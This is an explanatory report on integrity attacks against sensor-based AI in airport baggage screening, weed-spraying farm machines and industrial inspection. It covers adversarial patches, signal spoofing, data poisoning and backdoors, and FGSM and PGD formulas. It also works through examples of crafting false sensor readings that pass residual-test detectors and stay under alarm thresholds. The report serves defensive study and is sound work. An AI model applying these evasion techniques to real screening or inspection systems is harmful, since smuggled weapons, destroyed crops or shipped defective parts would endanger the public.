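# Integrity attacks on sensor-based AI in airport security, agriculture and industrial inspection

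## How the three kinds of system work and what an integrity attack is

Airports, farms and factories use software to assess physical objects from sensor data. At an airport checkpoint, a model searches X-ray images of bags for prohibited items. On a farm sprayer, a model distinguishes weeds from crops in camera images and opens nozzles over the weeds. On a production line, a model checks parts for scratches, cracks and missing components. Each model works only from numbers produced by a sensor. An integrity attack deliberately makes those numbers false while the system continues to use them as if they were true.

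In airport security, a model can mark a scan as clear when the bag holds a knife, and the traveller gets the bag back. In agriculture, a sprayer can classify soybean seedlings as weeds and kill them with herbicide. In industrial inspection, a system can score a metal part with a hairline crack as normal, and the part leaves the plant with the sound ones. These errors also happen without an attacker. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this, because a successful attack can look exactly like a routine mistake.

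### How the sensors form their data

A camera focuses light onto a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, circuits turn the charge into a number, and the grid of numbers is the image. A single camera records brightness, colour and direction but not distance, so a model has to infer size and depth from appearance. The camera also depends on an outside light source. A factory can enclose an inspection station and control the lamps, but a crop sprayer has to work in whatever sunlight there is.

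Lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds has travelled about 30 metres, to a surface about 15 metres away and back. Many such timings produce a point cloud with accurate distances but no colour, which is well suited to finding crop rows and obstacles.

Radar works similarly but uses radio waves. Many vehicle radars sweep the frequency of the outgoing wave and compare it with the returning one. The difference in frequency grows with the target's distance, and the Doppler shift, a further change in frequency, gives the target's speed. Radio waves pass through dust and fog that block a camera's view, but the resulting picture is coarse, so a radar may detect an object ahead but show little of its shape.

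A millimetre-wave body scanner uses radio waves with wavelengths short enough to produce a fairly sharp image. The waves pass through clothing and bounce off skin and off objects worn against it. Antennas record the strength and phase of the reflections, and a computer uses these measurements to reconstruct the reflecting surface. Software then identifies any region that looks out of place and marks its position on a generic outline of a body, and an officer checks that spot by hand.

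A baggage X-ray machine measures what gets through. For a beam of a single energy crossing a uniform material, the attenuation law is

I = I₀ exp(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity that enters, I the intensity that comes out, x the thickness, and μ a coefficient that depends on the material and on the energy of the X-rays. Take μ = 0.2 per centimetre, roughly the value for water at energies common in scanners. Five centimetres give μx = 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so 37% of the beam gets through. Ten centimetres let through about 14%. But a different material with μ = 0.8 and a thickness of 1.25 centimetres also gives μx = 1, and the detector records the same 37%. A single reading fixes only the product of the two quantities. Where several objects lie in the beam their products add up, which is why a flat X-ray image of a full bag is hard to read. Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in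 *STING-BEE*, a paper that introduces a baggage X-ray dataset and a model trained on it, list overlapping outlines among the causes of operator error, along with fatigue and rush-hour distraction.

Scanner makers recover the missing information in two ways. Measuring at two energies helps separate materials, because μ changes with energy differently in each material. Computed tomography (CT) takes views from many angles and solves for μ at every point in the bag. *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening* (Bahic, undated), a trade article that draws on interviews with three manufacturers, reports Smiths Detection's figure of hundreds of views per rotation. CT produces a 3-D image that an officer can rotate on a screen.

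Farm machines find their position using satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is one system). The receiver times radio signals from several satellites and computes its position. A method called RTK can reduce the error to centimetres using corrections from a reference receiver at a known location. This lets a machine steer straight, log where it has been and act on a map made earlier. TerraClear (2026), a US company that photographs whole fields, began selling weed maps for corn and soybeans in August 2026. The maps reach the grower on average the day after the images are taken, and RTK coordinates determine where the sprayer turns on. A sprayer that follows such a map doesn't need to detect weeds itself, but if its position is off by one row, it applies herbicide to the wrong row.

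*Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (Merryman-Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Florida Gulf Coast University, simulated a rice-paddy tractor that lost GNSS for 20 seconds and carried on with wheel and motion sensors. Its estimated position drifted by 2.46 metres, nearly five rows of corn at 20-inch spacing. A real machine could drift more or less, but the simulation shows why a farm machine needs regular position fixes from an outside source.

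### From the scene to the action, and four places to falsify it

Systems in all three settings go from scene to action in much the same stages. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on sensor hardware, divides a modern sensor into a transducer, which turns light or another physical quantity into an electrical signal; circuits that amplify, filter and digitise the signal; an interface that sends the numbers on; and a power supply. In a CT or body scanner, a computer then reconstructs an image from the raw measurements. The data travel over a cable or network to a model, which produces a label or score that leads to a physical action.

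Sensor data travel further in some systems than in others. The path is short in See & Spray, John Deere's camera-guided sprayer, where cameras on the boom send data to processors on the machine, which trigger individual nozzles (John Deere, 2025). *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes how factories send images of goods on a conveyor to a decision station, then send the results to a quality control centre, where staff use them to make decisions about production. Airport scanners are also increasingly networked. Bahic reports that one maker's scan results can steer bags through the handling system in real time.

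Someone who wants a false result can interfere with the object, the signal, the data or the training set.

Interfering with the object means changing how it appears to the sensor. The best-known form is the adversarial patch, a pattern confined to a small visible area and calculated to make a model err. The sensor works perfectly and every pixel is correct, so Xiao and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey, which covers flaws in the sensor. The attack still counts in the wider sense of integrity, because the system treats the data as representing something they do not.

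Interfering with the signal, or signal injection, means sending light, sound or radio energy at the sensor so that it records something that is not there or misses something that is. Spoofing is signal injection that imitates a genuine signal, such as a lidar echo or a satellite broadcast. Signal injection works because sensors respond to more than their designers intended. Xiao and colleagues sort these unwanted responses into two types. A sensor may react to the right kind of energy outside its design range, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound, or to the wrong kind of energy, as when laser light makes a microphone register sound.

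A third way to attack is to alter data in transit or storage, which requires access to a computer or network but no physical interference with the sensor or what it measures. An intruder could replace a scan, shift the coordinates in a weed map or edit an inspection record. Most published experiments with adversarial examples (inputs altered by calculation so that a model gets them wrong) use this method. The researcher changes pixels in a stored file, which assumes that a real attacker could reach the file.

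Longer data paths widen this opening. One example is remote and cross-lane screening, in which officers can review bag images away from the lane that produced them. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), the US congressional watchdog's yearly audit of large homeland-security purchases, describes a test of this capability that ended in August 2024. Evaluators judged it operationally effective, suitable with limitations and "not operationally resilient", and recommended more testing of its cyber resilience. By August 2025 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US checkpoints, had authority to use it anyway. The audit does not say what went wrong, so the result is a reason to ask about the network but does not prove that anyone could alter a scan.

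The remaining target is the training data. Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from, and it can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output when a chosen trigger appears. This is a concern when models are retrained often. Nuctech, a scanner manufacturer, told Bahic that it feeds new threat information into its models and sends updates to installed machines within weeks. This is a sensible response to new threats, but a corrupted example that got past the manufacturer's checks could affect every machine that takes the update, whereas a patch on an object affects only the scanner examining that object.

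### Integrity, its neighbours and plain bad luck

Security engineers distinguish integrity, availability and confidentiality, and Xiao and colleagues adapt all three to sensors. Integrity requires a measurement to reflect the physical quantity correctly, availability requires the sensor to keep working despite disturbance, and confidentiality requires that its measurements do not leak. Jamming a GNSS receiver with noise attacks availability. The machine loses its position but can detect the loss. In the simulated paddy tractor, the software switches to an outage mode and widens its estimate of error. Supplying a false but plausible position attacks integrity and triggers neither response, so the machine steers by that position as if it were correct.

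An attack in one category can make an attack in another easier. A thief who copies a model or a set of scans has breached only confidentiality, but may later use the copy to prepare false data.

Ordinary faults, such as mud on a lens, low sun, a worn X-ray source or slow calibration drift, also make data false without anyone intending it. Passenger Terminal Today reports that an October 2023 congressional hearing focused on GAO's finding that screening equipment can lose performance after TSA puts it into service. A change of hardware can have a similar effect. Velayudhan and colleagues cite work in which threat detectors failed more often on images from other manufacturers' scanners because the machines form images differently.

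An attack and a fault may produce identical data, and whether any test of the data could tell them apart is a theoretical question. In practice, they differ because an attacker chooses which bag, field or batch to target. Dirt settles on a lens regardless of what is in front of it, so its effect averages out over many bags or plants, and an operator can estimate it from past records. A system that errs once in a thousand ordinary cases may therefore err every time on a case that an attacker has prepared, and its record with dirty lenses is of little use in predicting this.

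### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

How much an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the inner workings of the model or system, including its numerical weights, and can calculate which change to the input will most affect the output. With black-box access, the attacker lacks this knowledge and has to learn from the system's responses or practise on a substitute. Most real situations fall in between. Xiao and colleagues find that most sensor studies assume the attacker has partial knowledge, gained from documents or an identical device, and no physical access to the victim's sensor. Anybody with the money can buy a sprayer and take it apart. Checkpoint software is harder to obtain, and in a factory the person most likely to know the system well is an employee or a supplier.

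White-box results are best read as a worst case for the defender. They show that a model has a weakness, but not whether an outsider could find it. The designer of an adaptive attack knows both the model and its defence. A defence is easier to get through testing if the tests include only attackers who don't know about it.

Four measures recur in the research. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that a detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 5%, a thousand harmless bags lead to 50 needless searches. This rate means little without the detection rate, since a scanner that flags nothing has no false alarms but also detects no threats. GAO, in a 2019 report, describes TSA's detection standards as setting a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate.

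AUC measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad example above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but a factory has to set a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold it can use.

Mean average precision (mAP) applies to models that draw boxes around objects and label them. A box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box by enough. The evaluator ranks all boxes by the model's confidence, goes down the list while tracking how many boxes are correct and how many real objects the model has found, and combines these counts into a score for each type of object. The mAP is the mean of these scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The paddy-weed detector that Merryman-Smith and colleagues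 rebuilt had scored 94.1 in its original publication, on ordinary images of nine classes of plant. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A model that gets 95 of 100 images right, but only 40 after an attacker alters them, has a robust accuracy of 40%. This figure depends on the attack as well as the model, so a weak attack will make any model look robust.

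### How far the systems have spread, and where a person still looks

US airports are slowly replacing flat X-ray with CT at checkpoints. By September 2025 TSA had installed 1,011 of the 2,263 CT systems it plans (about 45%), according to GAO, and limited funding could delay completion until fiscal year 2044. TSA (2022) described algorithms searching the 3-D image and officers then rotating it to examine any threat. Community Impact's *New scanning technology planned for Dallas Fort Worth International Airport in 2026* (2025) also describes officers working with AI.

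Manufacturers are selling more automated systems. Smiths Detection told Bahic about "alarm-only viewing", in which operators see only the bags that the software has flagged, and Nuctech described a scheme in which AI clears most bags by itself. These are vendors' accounts of what their products can do, and they don't establish how many lanes run that way. In an alarm-only lane, operators can correct a false alarm but never see a bag that the software has wrongly cleared, so an attacker has to get an item past only the software.

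Farms have adopted sensor-based AI faster. John Deere says See & Spray covered more than five million acres in the 2025 season and cut the use of non-residual herbicide by nearly half on average. The figure for 2026 was about 12 million acres, and roughly a third of the company's early North American sprayer orders included the technology, according to MarketBeat's *Deere & Company Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026) reports that the second generation works in wheat, barley, canola, sugar beets and edible beans as well as corn and soybeans, and can vary the dose of fungicide or nutrients with the amount of living plant it detects. The cameras therefore now control how much product a crop gets as well as whether it gets any.

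A driver usually still sits in the cab. In an interview with Daily (2026), in *Inside John Deere's tech innovation strategy*, a Deere vice-president described productivity gains of up to 20% from automation on a combine harvester "with an operator still in the cab". The driver can stop for a ditch or a blocked nozzle, but would struggle to check the spraying decisions, because See & Spray scans over 2,500 square feet a second at up to 15 miles an hour. Those decisions are checked days later, when someone walks the field. The new sprayers also produce maps of weed pressure and crop emergence, but according to AgriNews the maps come from the same cameras, so if the cameras recorded something false, the map may well contain the same error.

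Comparable figures for factories are harder to find. Alzarooni and colleagues count a rise of nearly 380% in publications on industrial anomaly detection between 2019 and 2023, though this is a better measure of research interest than of use on production lines. They write that automated inspection is appealing because human inspectors tire, disagree with one another and judge by their own tolerance for risk, and because a circuit-board component may spend less than ten seconds under the camera. People now mostly work at the end of the process, where they review rejected parts and statistics, neither of which would reveal a cracked part that the model passed.

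### Who might gain, and what a wrong decision costs

The motives below are inferred from who would profit, not from a count of cases. At an airport, the most obvious attackers are smugglers and people planning violence, who want the system to miss what they are carrying. Someone who wants disruption could instead trigger enough false alarms to fill the search tables and teach staff to distrust the machine. A missed weapon is the more serious error because it can lead to deaths, while a needless search takes minutes.

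On a farm, an extortionist or a hostile state could want damage at scale, while a neighbour in a dispute might settle for one field. Others might want to change a bill, because Deere's savings guarantee ties the fee for See & Spray to the acres left unsprayed, and the machine's own record helps to settle it. Merryman-Smith and colleagues point out that some errors do more harm than others, which the usual accuracy scores ignore. A farmer can spray a missed weed later but can't undo herbicide sprayed on the crop. Their simulated tractor looks for rice and treats everything else as a possible weed, and a rule forbids spraying anything the model has labelled as rice. The rule is a good guard against careless downstream software, but it doesn't help when false data keep the model from recognising the rice, because an unrecognised rice plant counts as a possible weed.

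In a factory, the person with the clearest motive for an attack may be a legitimate participant, such as a supplier whose parts are marginal or a manager whose bonus depends on yield. A saboteur might want sound parts rejected, which wastes material and stops the line, or cracked parts shipped. Alzarooni and colleagues list product liability and injury among the results of overlooked defects. These may occur years after the camera recorded the part, when the manufacturer may no longer have the image that would show whether the inspection failed by accident.

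## Theory: when false sensor data can be told from true data

Comparing sensors cannot expose an attack that leaves their readings in agreement. Most of the theory follows from this. Power and control engineers developed it, largely between 2009 and 2015, for systems whose readings are simple sums of the quantities they measure. Cameras and X-ray scanners are more complicated, but the simple case has exact answers that show the benefits and limits of buying extra sensors.

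### The residual test and its blind spot

Suppose m sensors measure n unknown quantities. Write the readings as a list y and the unknowns as a list x. Then

y = Hx + a + e

where e is ordinary noise, a is whatever the attacker adds, and H is a table of known coefficients with one row for each sensor. The row gives the contribution of each unknown to that sensor's reading. If three range sensors mounted side by side all measure the distance to the same wall, there is one unknown and H is a column of three ones.

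The system estimates x by finding the x̂ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the predicted readings Hx̂ and the actual readings y. For equally noisy sensors, this estimate is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy, where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. With the three range sensors, it is the average of their readings. The remaining difference, r = y − Hx̂, is called the residual. The usual test divides the sum of the squared residuals by the variance of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed and nobody interferes, the result follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so an engineer can look up the threshold for any desired false alarm rate. The test needs more sensors than unknowns, because with equal numbers some x̂ fits any readings perfectly and the residual is always zero.

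Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this test. Let y now stand for the readings before the attack, and let the attacker choose any list of errors c and add a = Hc. The new estimate is

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(y + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀH)⁻¹ cancels HᵀH and leaves c. The new residual is

(y + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂ = r

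Adding Hc to the readings makes the estimate wrong by exactly c and leaves the residual unchanged. Since Hx + Hc = H(x + c), the false readings are the ones that uncompromised sensors would have produced if the true value had been x + c, so no test on those readings alone can detect the attack. Detecting it requires outside knowledge, such as another sensor or a physical limit on how fast x can change. The attacker has to know H but not x or the readings.

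The attacker must falsify one sensor for each nonzero entry of Hc, so the attack is easier when there are few of them. In the longer version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters. In most cases, the attacker could introduce a chosen error into one quantity by altering only ten meters. Each meter measures only its own part of the grid, so few meters' readings depend on any one quantity, and the remaining 1,100 or so do not reveal the attack. Liu, Ning and Reiter also proved that anyone who controls more than m − n meters can always find an addition to the readings that the test does not detect.

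The paper also describes obstacles to the attack. The attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance, and access to meters that are often in guarded substations. The linear equations only approximate a large grid, and an experienced operator might notice a problem. Some of these obstacles are smaller on a farm machine, whose sensors stay in the same places for years and are laid out identically on every machine of that model.

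### Three range sensors

The three sensors facing a wall, each with noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, read 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9 m. The average is 10.0, the residuals are 0, 0.1 and −0.1, and their squares add up to 0.02. Dividing by the noise variance of 0.01 gives a test value of 2. With two degrees of freedom, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 5.99, so the readings pass. The table shows how the result changes as an attacker adds 4 m to more of the readings.

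| Sensors shifted | Readings (m) | Average (m) | Median (m) | Test value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2 | No |
| One | 10.0, 10.1, 13.9 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 989 | Yes |
| Two | 10.0, 14.1, 13.9 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 1,069 | Yes |
| All three | 14.0, 14.1, 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 2 | No |

With one false sensor, the alarm sounds and the median still gives a usable distance. With two, the alarm sounds but the median is nearly 4 m out. Liu, Ning and Reiter describe a rule, dating back to 1970, that discards the reading with the largest residual and repeats the test. Here the rule makes things worse, because the largest residual belongs to the one correct sensor, at −2.67 m against 1.43 m and 1.23 m for the false ones. The remaining two sensors give 14.0 m, the test value drops to 2 against a new threshold of 3.84, and the machine continues with the wrong distance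 and no alarm. Shifting all three sensors is the case a = Hc, with c = 4 m.

An attacker can also stay under the threshold. Moving only the third sensor by 0.43 m gives a test value of about 5.7, which passes and shifts the average by 14 cm. A real machine would use a higher threshold, because at a 5% false alarm rate, a system that takes ten readings a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. In any system, reducing false alarms this way lets larger false shifts go undetected. Here, cutting the rate to one in a million raises the threshold to about 27.6. The test still easily catches a 4 m shift in one or two sensors, but the attacker can now move the third sensor by 0.78 m without an alarm.

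Nor does a value of 989 prove an attack, since a loose bracket could produce it too.

### How many sensors can be false

The system in the example can correct one false sensor, can detect but not correct two, and can't detect three. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the general rule for correction in systems that change over time. The state follows a known linear equation, x(t+1) = Ax(t), and p sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t), where C maps the state to sensor readings, as H did above. The attacker controls up to q sensors and can make them report anything.

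The defender can recover the true state if and only if any two different starting states would give different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point in the period observed. In symbols, for every nonzero z,

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

where T is the number of time steps (the small T here is part of an exponent and has nothing to do with exchanging rows and columns) and supp picks out the sensors with a nonzero entry. To see why the number is 2q, imagine two states, A and B, that differ on only 2q sensors. The truth is A. The attacker makes q of those sensors report what they would report under B. Half of the sensors that could settle the question now point to A and half to B, and nothing in the data shows which half is false.

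The number of correctable sensors is therefore always less than p/2. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems, in the mathematical sense of "almost all", reach the maximum, which is one false sensor out of three or four and two out of five or six. Real machines can still fall well short of it, because their equations contain many exact zeros where a sensor doesn't measure part of the system, as when a wheel sensor records nothing about the weeds.

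Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, put the condition in a form that is easier to apply. A system can recover from s false sensors if its state can still be worked out after losing any 2s of its sensors. A tractor with one GNSS receiver and a dozen wheel and motion sensors doesn't meet this condition for absolute position. Without the receiver, its sensors measure only how it has moved, not where it is on the earth. The tractor therefore can't recover from even one false sensor, however many wheel and motion sensors it carries. It would need three separate sources of position to recover if one were false.

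These theorems make strong assumptions: the equations are linear and known to the defender, the readings contain no noise, and the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that seizing a sensor takes much longer than running the estimate. Later work relaxes the others. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) extends the approach to noisy sensors, where exact recovery is no longer possible. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the idea of removing sensors to nonlinear systems. For a single quantity, Mo and Sinopoli (2015) conclude in *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* that if half or more of the measurements may be false, the estimator with the best worst-case performance ignores them all and relies on what the operator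 knew beforehand. A designer who thinks two of the three range sensors might be false would do better to use an earlier, trusted distance to the wall than the sensor readings.

When there are only a few sensors, a computer can find the smallest set of false ones that explains the data by trying every subset, of which six sensors have only 64. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of sensors grows.

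The assumption that matters most in practice is that the theorems count falsified sensors regardless of how much work it takes to falsify each one. A single false satellite broadcast can reach every GNSS receiver on a tractor, so three receivers may all shift together, as in the last row of the table. Similarly, one misleading pattern can fool three cameras that are all looking at it. Buyers should count independent signals, because a specification sheet that lists twelve sensors may describe only two or three such signals.

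### Secret changes that should come back in the readings

The methods so far are passive: they wait for data and then examine them. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive detection can fail against an attacker who knows the system's model and has access to some of its inputs and outputs. In a replay attack, the intruder doesn't need the model and only has to record readings during normal operation and play them back while doing damage. Sinopoli compares this in *TRUST Security Seminar* to intruders feeding old footage to a security camera's screen.

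Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed replay attacks in 2009, and *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, sets out the results. Detection depends on whether the mismatch between the old recording and the controller's current estimate grows or dies away. In systems where it grows, the residual test is eventually certain to catch the attack. In systems where it dies away, the detection rate falls to the false alarm rate, so the alarm goes off no more often during an attack than in normal operation.

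Their remedy is physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random variation to each command and checks that the readings respond as the physics predicts. A tractor could steer a few centimetres left and right at random and look for the same wobble in its reported position. If an attacker replayed last week's recording, the wobble would not match. The average test value per time step equals the number of sensors when all is well, and under replay it rises by an amount proportional to the variance of the watermark. The loss in control performance is also proportional to that variance, so doubling it doubles both the rise in the test value and the loss in performance, which for the tractor means more crooked rows. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) describes this trade-off as conceding control performance to gain detection.

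Watermarking depends on keeping the random signal secret from the attacker. According to *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems*, earlier designs assumed that the attacker wouldn't use live access to the system's channels to construct false outputs. An attacker who knows the model and reads the commands as they are sent can calculate the correct response to each one, including the effect of the watermark. Researchers are still adjusting the designs. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) builds the random signal from delayed estimates of the system's own state. This aims to improve detection with less loss of control performance, but it makes the analysis much harder.

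Another variant marks each sensor's output and removes the mark at the receiving end. This does not reduce control performance, but it protects the data only between the sensor and the computer. If the sensor records a false echo, that echo still gets a valid mark.

The principle suits radar and lidar particularly well because they measure by emitting a signal. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) have such a sensor vary its signal at random. In the simplest form, the sensor stops transmitting at moments nobody else can predict. A real echo stops when the signal stops, so anything that arrives during the silence came from another source. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to notice the silence and switch off in time, and no physical transmitter can do that instantly. Faster computers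 don't help, because the delay is in the hardware. The sensor can also weaken its signal for a while before stopping, which makes the moment it stops harder to detect.

The method of Shoukry and colleagues is also limited by its assumptions that the attacker can't touch the sensor and that the measured object is trustworthy. A baggage X-ray machine also sends out its own beam, so in principle it could issue challenges of this kind, but they wouldn't detect a smuggler who manipulates the bag rather than the beam.

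An ordinary camera has no signal of its own to vary, because it only records the light that reaches it. A GNSS receiver also only receives signals, which is why the tractor had to wobble. An enclosed inspection station can partly get around this because it controls its lamps. It could dim them in a secret pattern and check that the pictures darken in step. This would show that the pictures are live, but not that a surface that looks unscratched in them really is.

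### From the scene to the number

The letter a in the measurement model conceals a practical question, which is whether an attacker can actually produce the addition the algebra calls for. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, a survey of attacks that use physical signals, provide a way to think about it. They treat the sensor's components, from the transducer to the converter that digitises the signal, as links in a chain. Component i receives a legitimate signal xᵢ and some noise nᵢ, and passes on

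xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

where the function fᵢ describes how the component behaves. An attacker's signal joins the noise, so nᵢ becomes nᵢ + aᵢ′. Each component accepts whatever the one before it delivers, and a false signal that gets in anywhere travels on to the end.

Yan and colleagues divide attacks into two kinds of step, injection and shaping. Injection puts energy into the sensor system, either through the transducer, as when laser light hits a lidar, or by bypassing it, as when a wire inside the device acts as an antenna. Shaping exploits a component's imperfections to turn that energy into the false reading the attacker wants. For example, an amplifier driven beyond its range clips, and the genuine signal is lost. A converter that samples too slowly records a fast vibration as a slow one. Many attacks consist of five steps or fewer, and a defence has to block only one step to stop the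 attack.

As evidence that the model is useful, they show that 2013 work on microphones and 2015 work on gyroscopes contained the pieces of an attack on accelerometers published in 2017. This is suggestive, but it's easy to predict a result you already know. Their two forecasts, one for magnetometers and one for a further attack on accelerometers, are a better test.

The chain also makes the algebraic result less discouraging. Shifting three readings by 4 m is easy in the equations, but with real devices of different types, the attacker needs a separate route into each one and fine control over the result. Some routes only blind a sensor or make its output jump around, and a residual test is good at catching such crude interference. The survey does not cover attacks on the data after the converter or changes to the object itself.

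### Images have no simple H

*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) writes a camera image as z = G(x), where x is the state of the world and G is an unknown, nonlinear function with a very large number of outputs. Because no table of coefficients turns the state into an image, the paper's attacker replaces the whole image instead of adding something to it. The replacement is the image the camera would have taken if the vehicle had been somewhere else. This is the counterpart of a = Hc, since the false data again match a different but possible state of the world.

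Khazraei and colleagues ask when such an attack can escape every possible detector, and they find sufficient conditions. The danger is greater if the machine would veer off quickly without control and, less obviously, if its controller is good at bringing it back. An attacker who can estimate the machine's true state closely enough can make the chance of staying hidden as close to certain as they like. For linear machines, the attacker does not even need that estimate. In these proofs, the attacker knows exactly how the machine moves, can produce convincing pictures on demand, and may also have to falsify other sensors. Khazraei and colleagues also note that most detectors can find cruder attacks, such as patches designed purely for maximum disruption.

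A defender can check each image from a vehicle against the one before, because the vehicle's position limits where it can be a moment later. This check doesn't work for a baggage scanner, because one suitcase doesn't help predict the next. There is also no equation that gives the pixels for a label such as "knife" or "soybean seedling", since countless different images fit the same label.

When a neural network estimates position, the residual includes an error that nobody can calculate exactly. Khazraei and colleagues assume that this error stays below some bound, but only near the conditions the network was trained on. An anomaly detector for images is a model trained mostly on normal examples that scores how far a new image departs from them. A chi-square table can't supply its threshold, so the engineer scores a few thousand ordinary images and picks a cut-off that flags, say, 5% of them.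 That rate holds for similar images, but an attacker can send a different kind.

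## Experiments on stored images of crops and manufactured parts

The easiest way to study an attack on an image model is to alter a stored photograph, run the model on it and record the output. One computer can repeat this thousands of times, and nobody has to print a sticker, visit a field or stop a production line. However, such an experiment assumes that an attacker could access the file, and usually that the attacker has a copy of the model.

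### Calculating a false image

For any single image, an attacker can calculate a neural network's gradient, which is nearly as useful as the table of coefficients H would be for a linear system. The gradient lists how fast the model's error would grow if each number in the image rose. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model and reduce its error, but an attacker can use them to adjust the image and increase the error without changing the model.

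The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the adjustment in one step. Mwaibale, Mduma and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing detection of common bean diseases*, who used it to train a classifier for bean leaves, write it as

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, J the error and ∇ₓJ the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, and ε sets the size of the change. With ε = 2/255, every value in the image moves up or down by two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which people can't see.

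Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose that raising any one of them from black to full brightness would shift the model's score by 0.001. If FGSM moves every number by 2/255 of that range, each in the harmful direction, the shifts add up to about 1.5. Random noise of the same size moves some numbers in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so the shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 0.0035, more than 400 times smaller.

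The gradient is accurate only close to the image for which the attacker calculated it, so one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, used this version against factory inspection models:

xₙ₊₁ = P(xₙ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, y)))

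Here α is the step size, L is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and P brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit. PGD is usually a much stronger attack than FGSM.

An adversarial patch relies on the same gradients as PGD, but PGD can change every pixel slightly, while a patch can change the pixels in one small area by any amount. People can see a patch, though they may take it for a sticker or a blemish. Invisible changes suit an attacker who can edit image files, because a difference of two steps in 255 would easily be lost when the image was printed and photographed. Researchers see patches as more realistic because somebody could, in principle, put one in the scene. In most of the crop research, however, the patch is a square pasted into an image file.

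### Patches on cassava leaves

*AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on crops. The test used 21,397 photographs of the leaves of cassava, a major food crop in the tropics. The photographs came from Uganda, and farmers took most of them. Specialists had sorted the images into healthy leaves, three diseases and mite damage. The researchers used 17,117 images for training and 4,280 for testing, and cropped each to 224 by 224 pixels.

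The main targets were vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut an image into squares and calculate how strongly each square should influence the others. These models divide the image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. One patch replaces one square, or about 0.5% of the image, and four cover about 2%. The white-box attack chooses squares by combining the model's internal attention scores with the visual texture of the leaf, then adjusts their pixels over 200 rounds of gradient steps. It gives extra weight to the classes that are hardest to attack, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

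| Model | Accuracy without attack | One patch | Four patches | Four patches in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 85.1% | 68.0% | 38.8% | 41.4% |
| DeiT | 71.1% | 55.9% | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| Simple-ViT | 75.0% | 47.9% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| DeepViT | 70.6% | 42.8% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| ViT-S | 73.5% | 28.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, four patches reduce the robust accuracy of most ViTs to nearly zero. This is true of ViT-S and roughly true of Simple-ViT and DeepViT, but DeiT keeps 25% and ViT-B keeps 39%. A developer would be most likely to choose ViT-B, because it is the most accurate of the five on ordinary images. Its failure is still serious, since it loses more than half of its correct answers when 2% of the image changes.

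Patches placed at random worked almost as well as patches in carefully chosen positions. With four patches, the largest gap was about four percentage points, and random positions did very slightly better on ViT-S. Most of the damage therefore comes from the calculated pattern, so a defence for these models that protected only the "important" parts of a leaf would probably achieve little.

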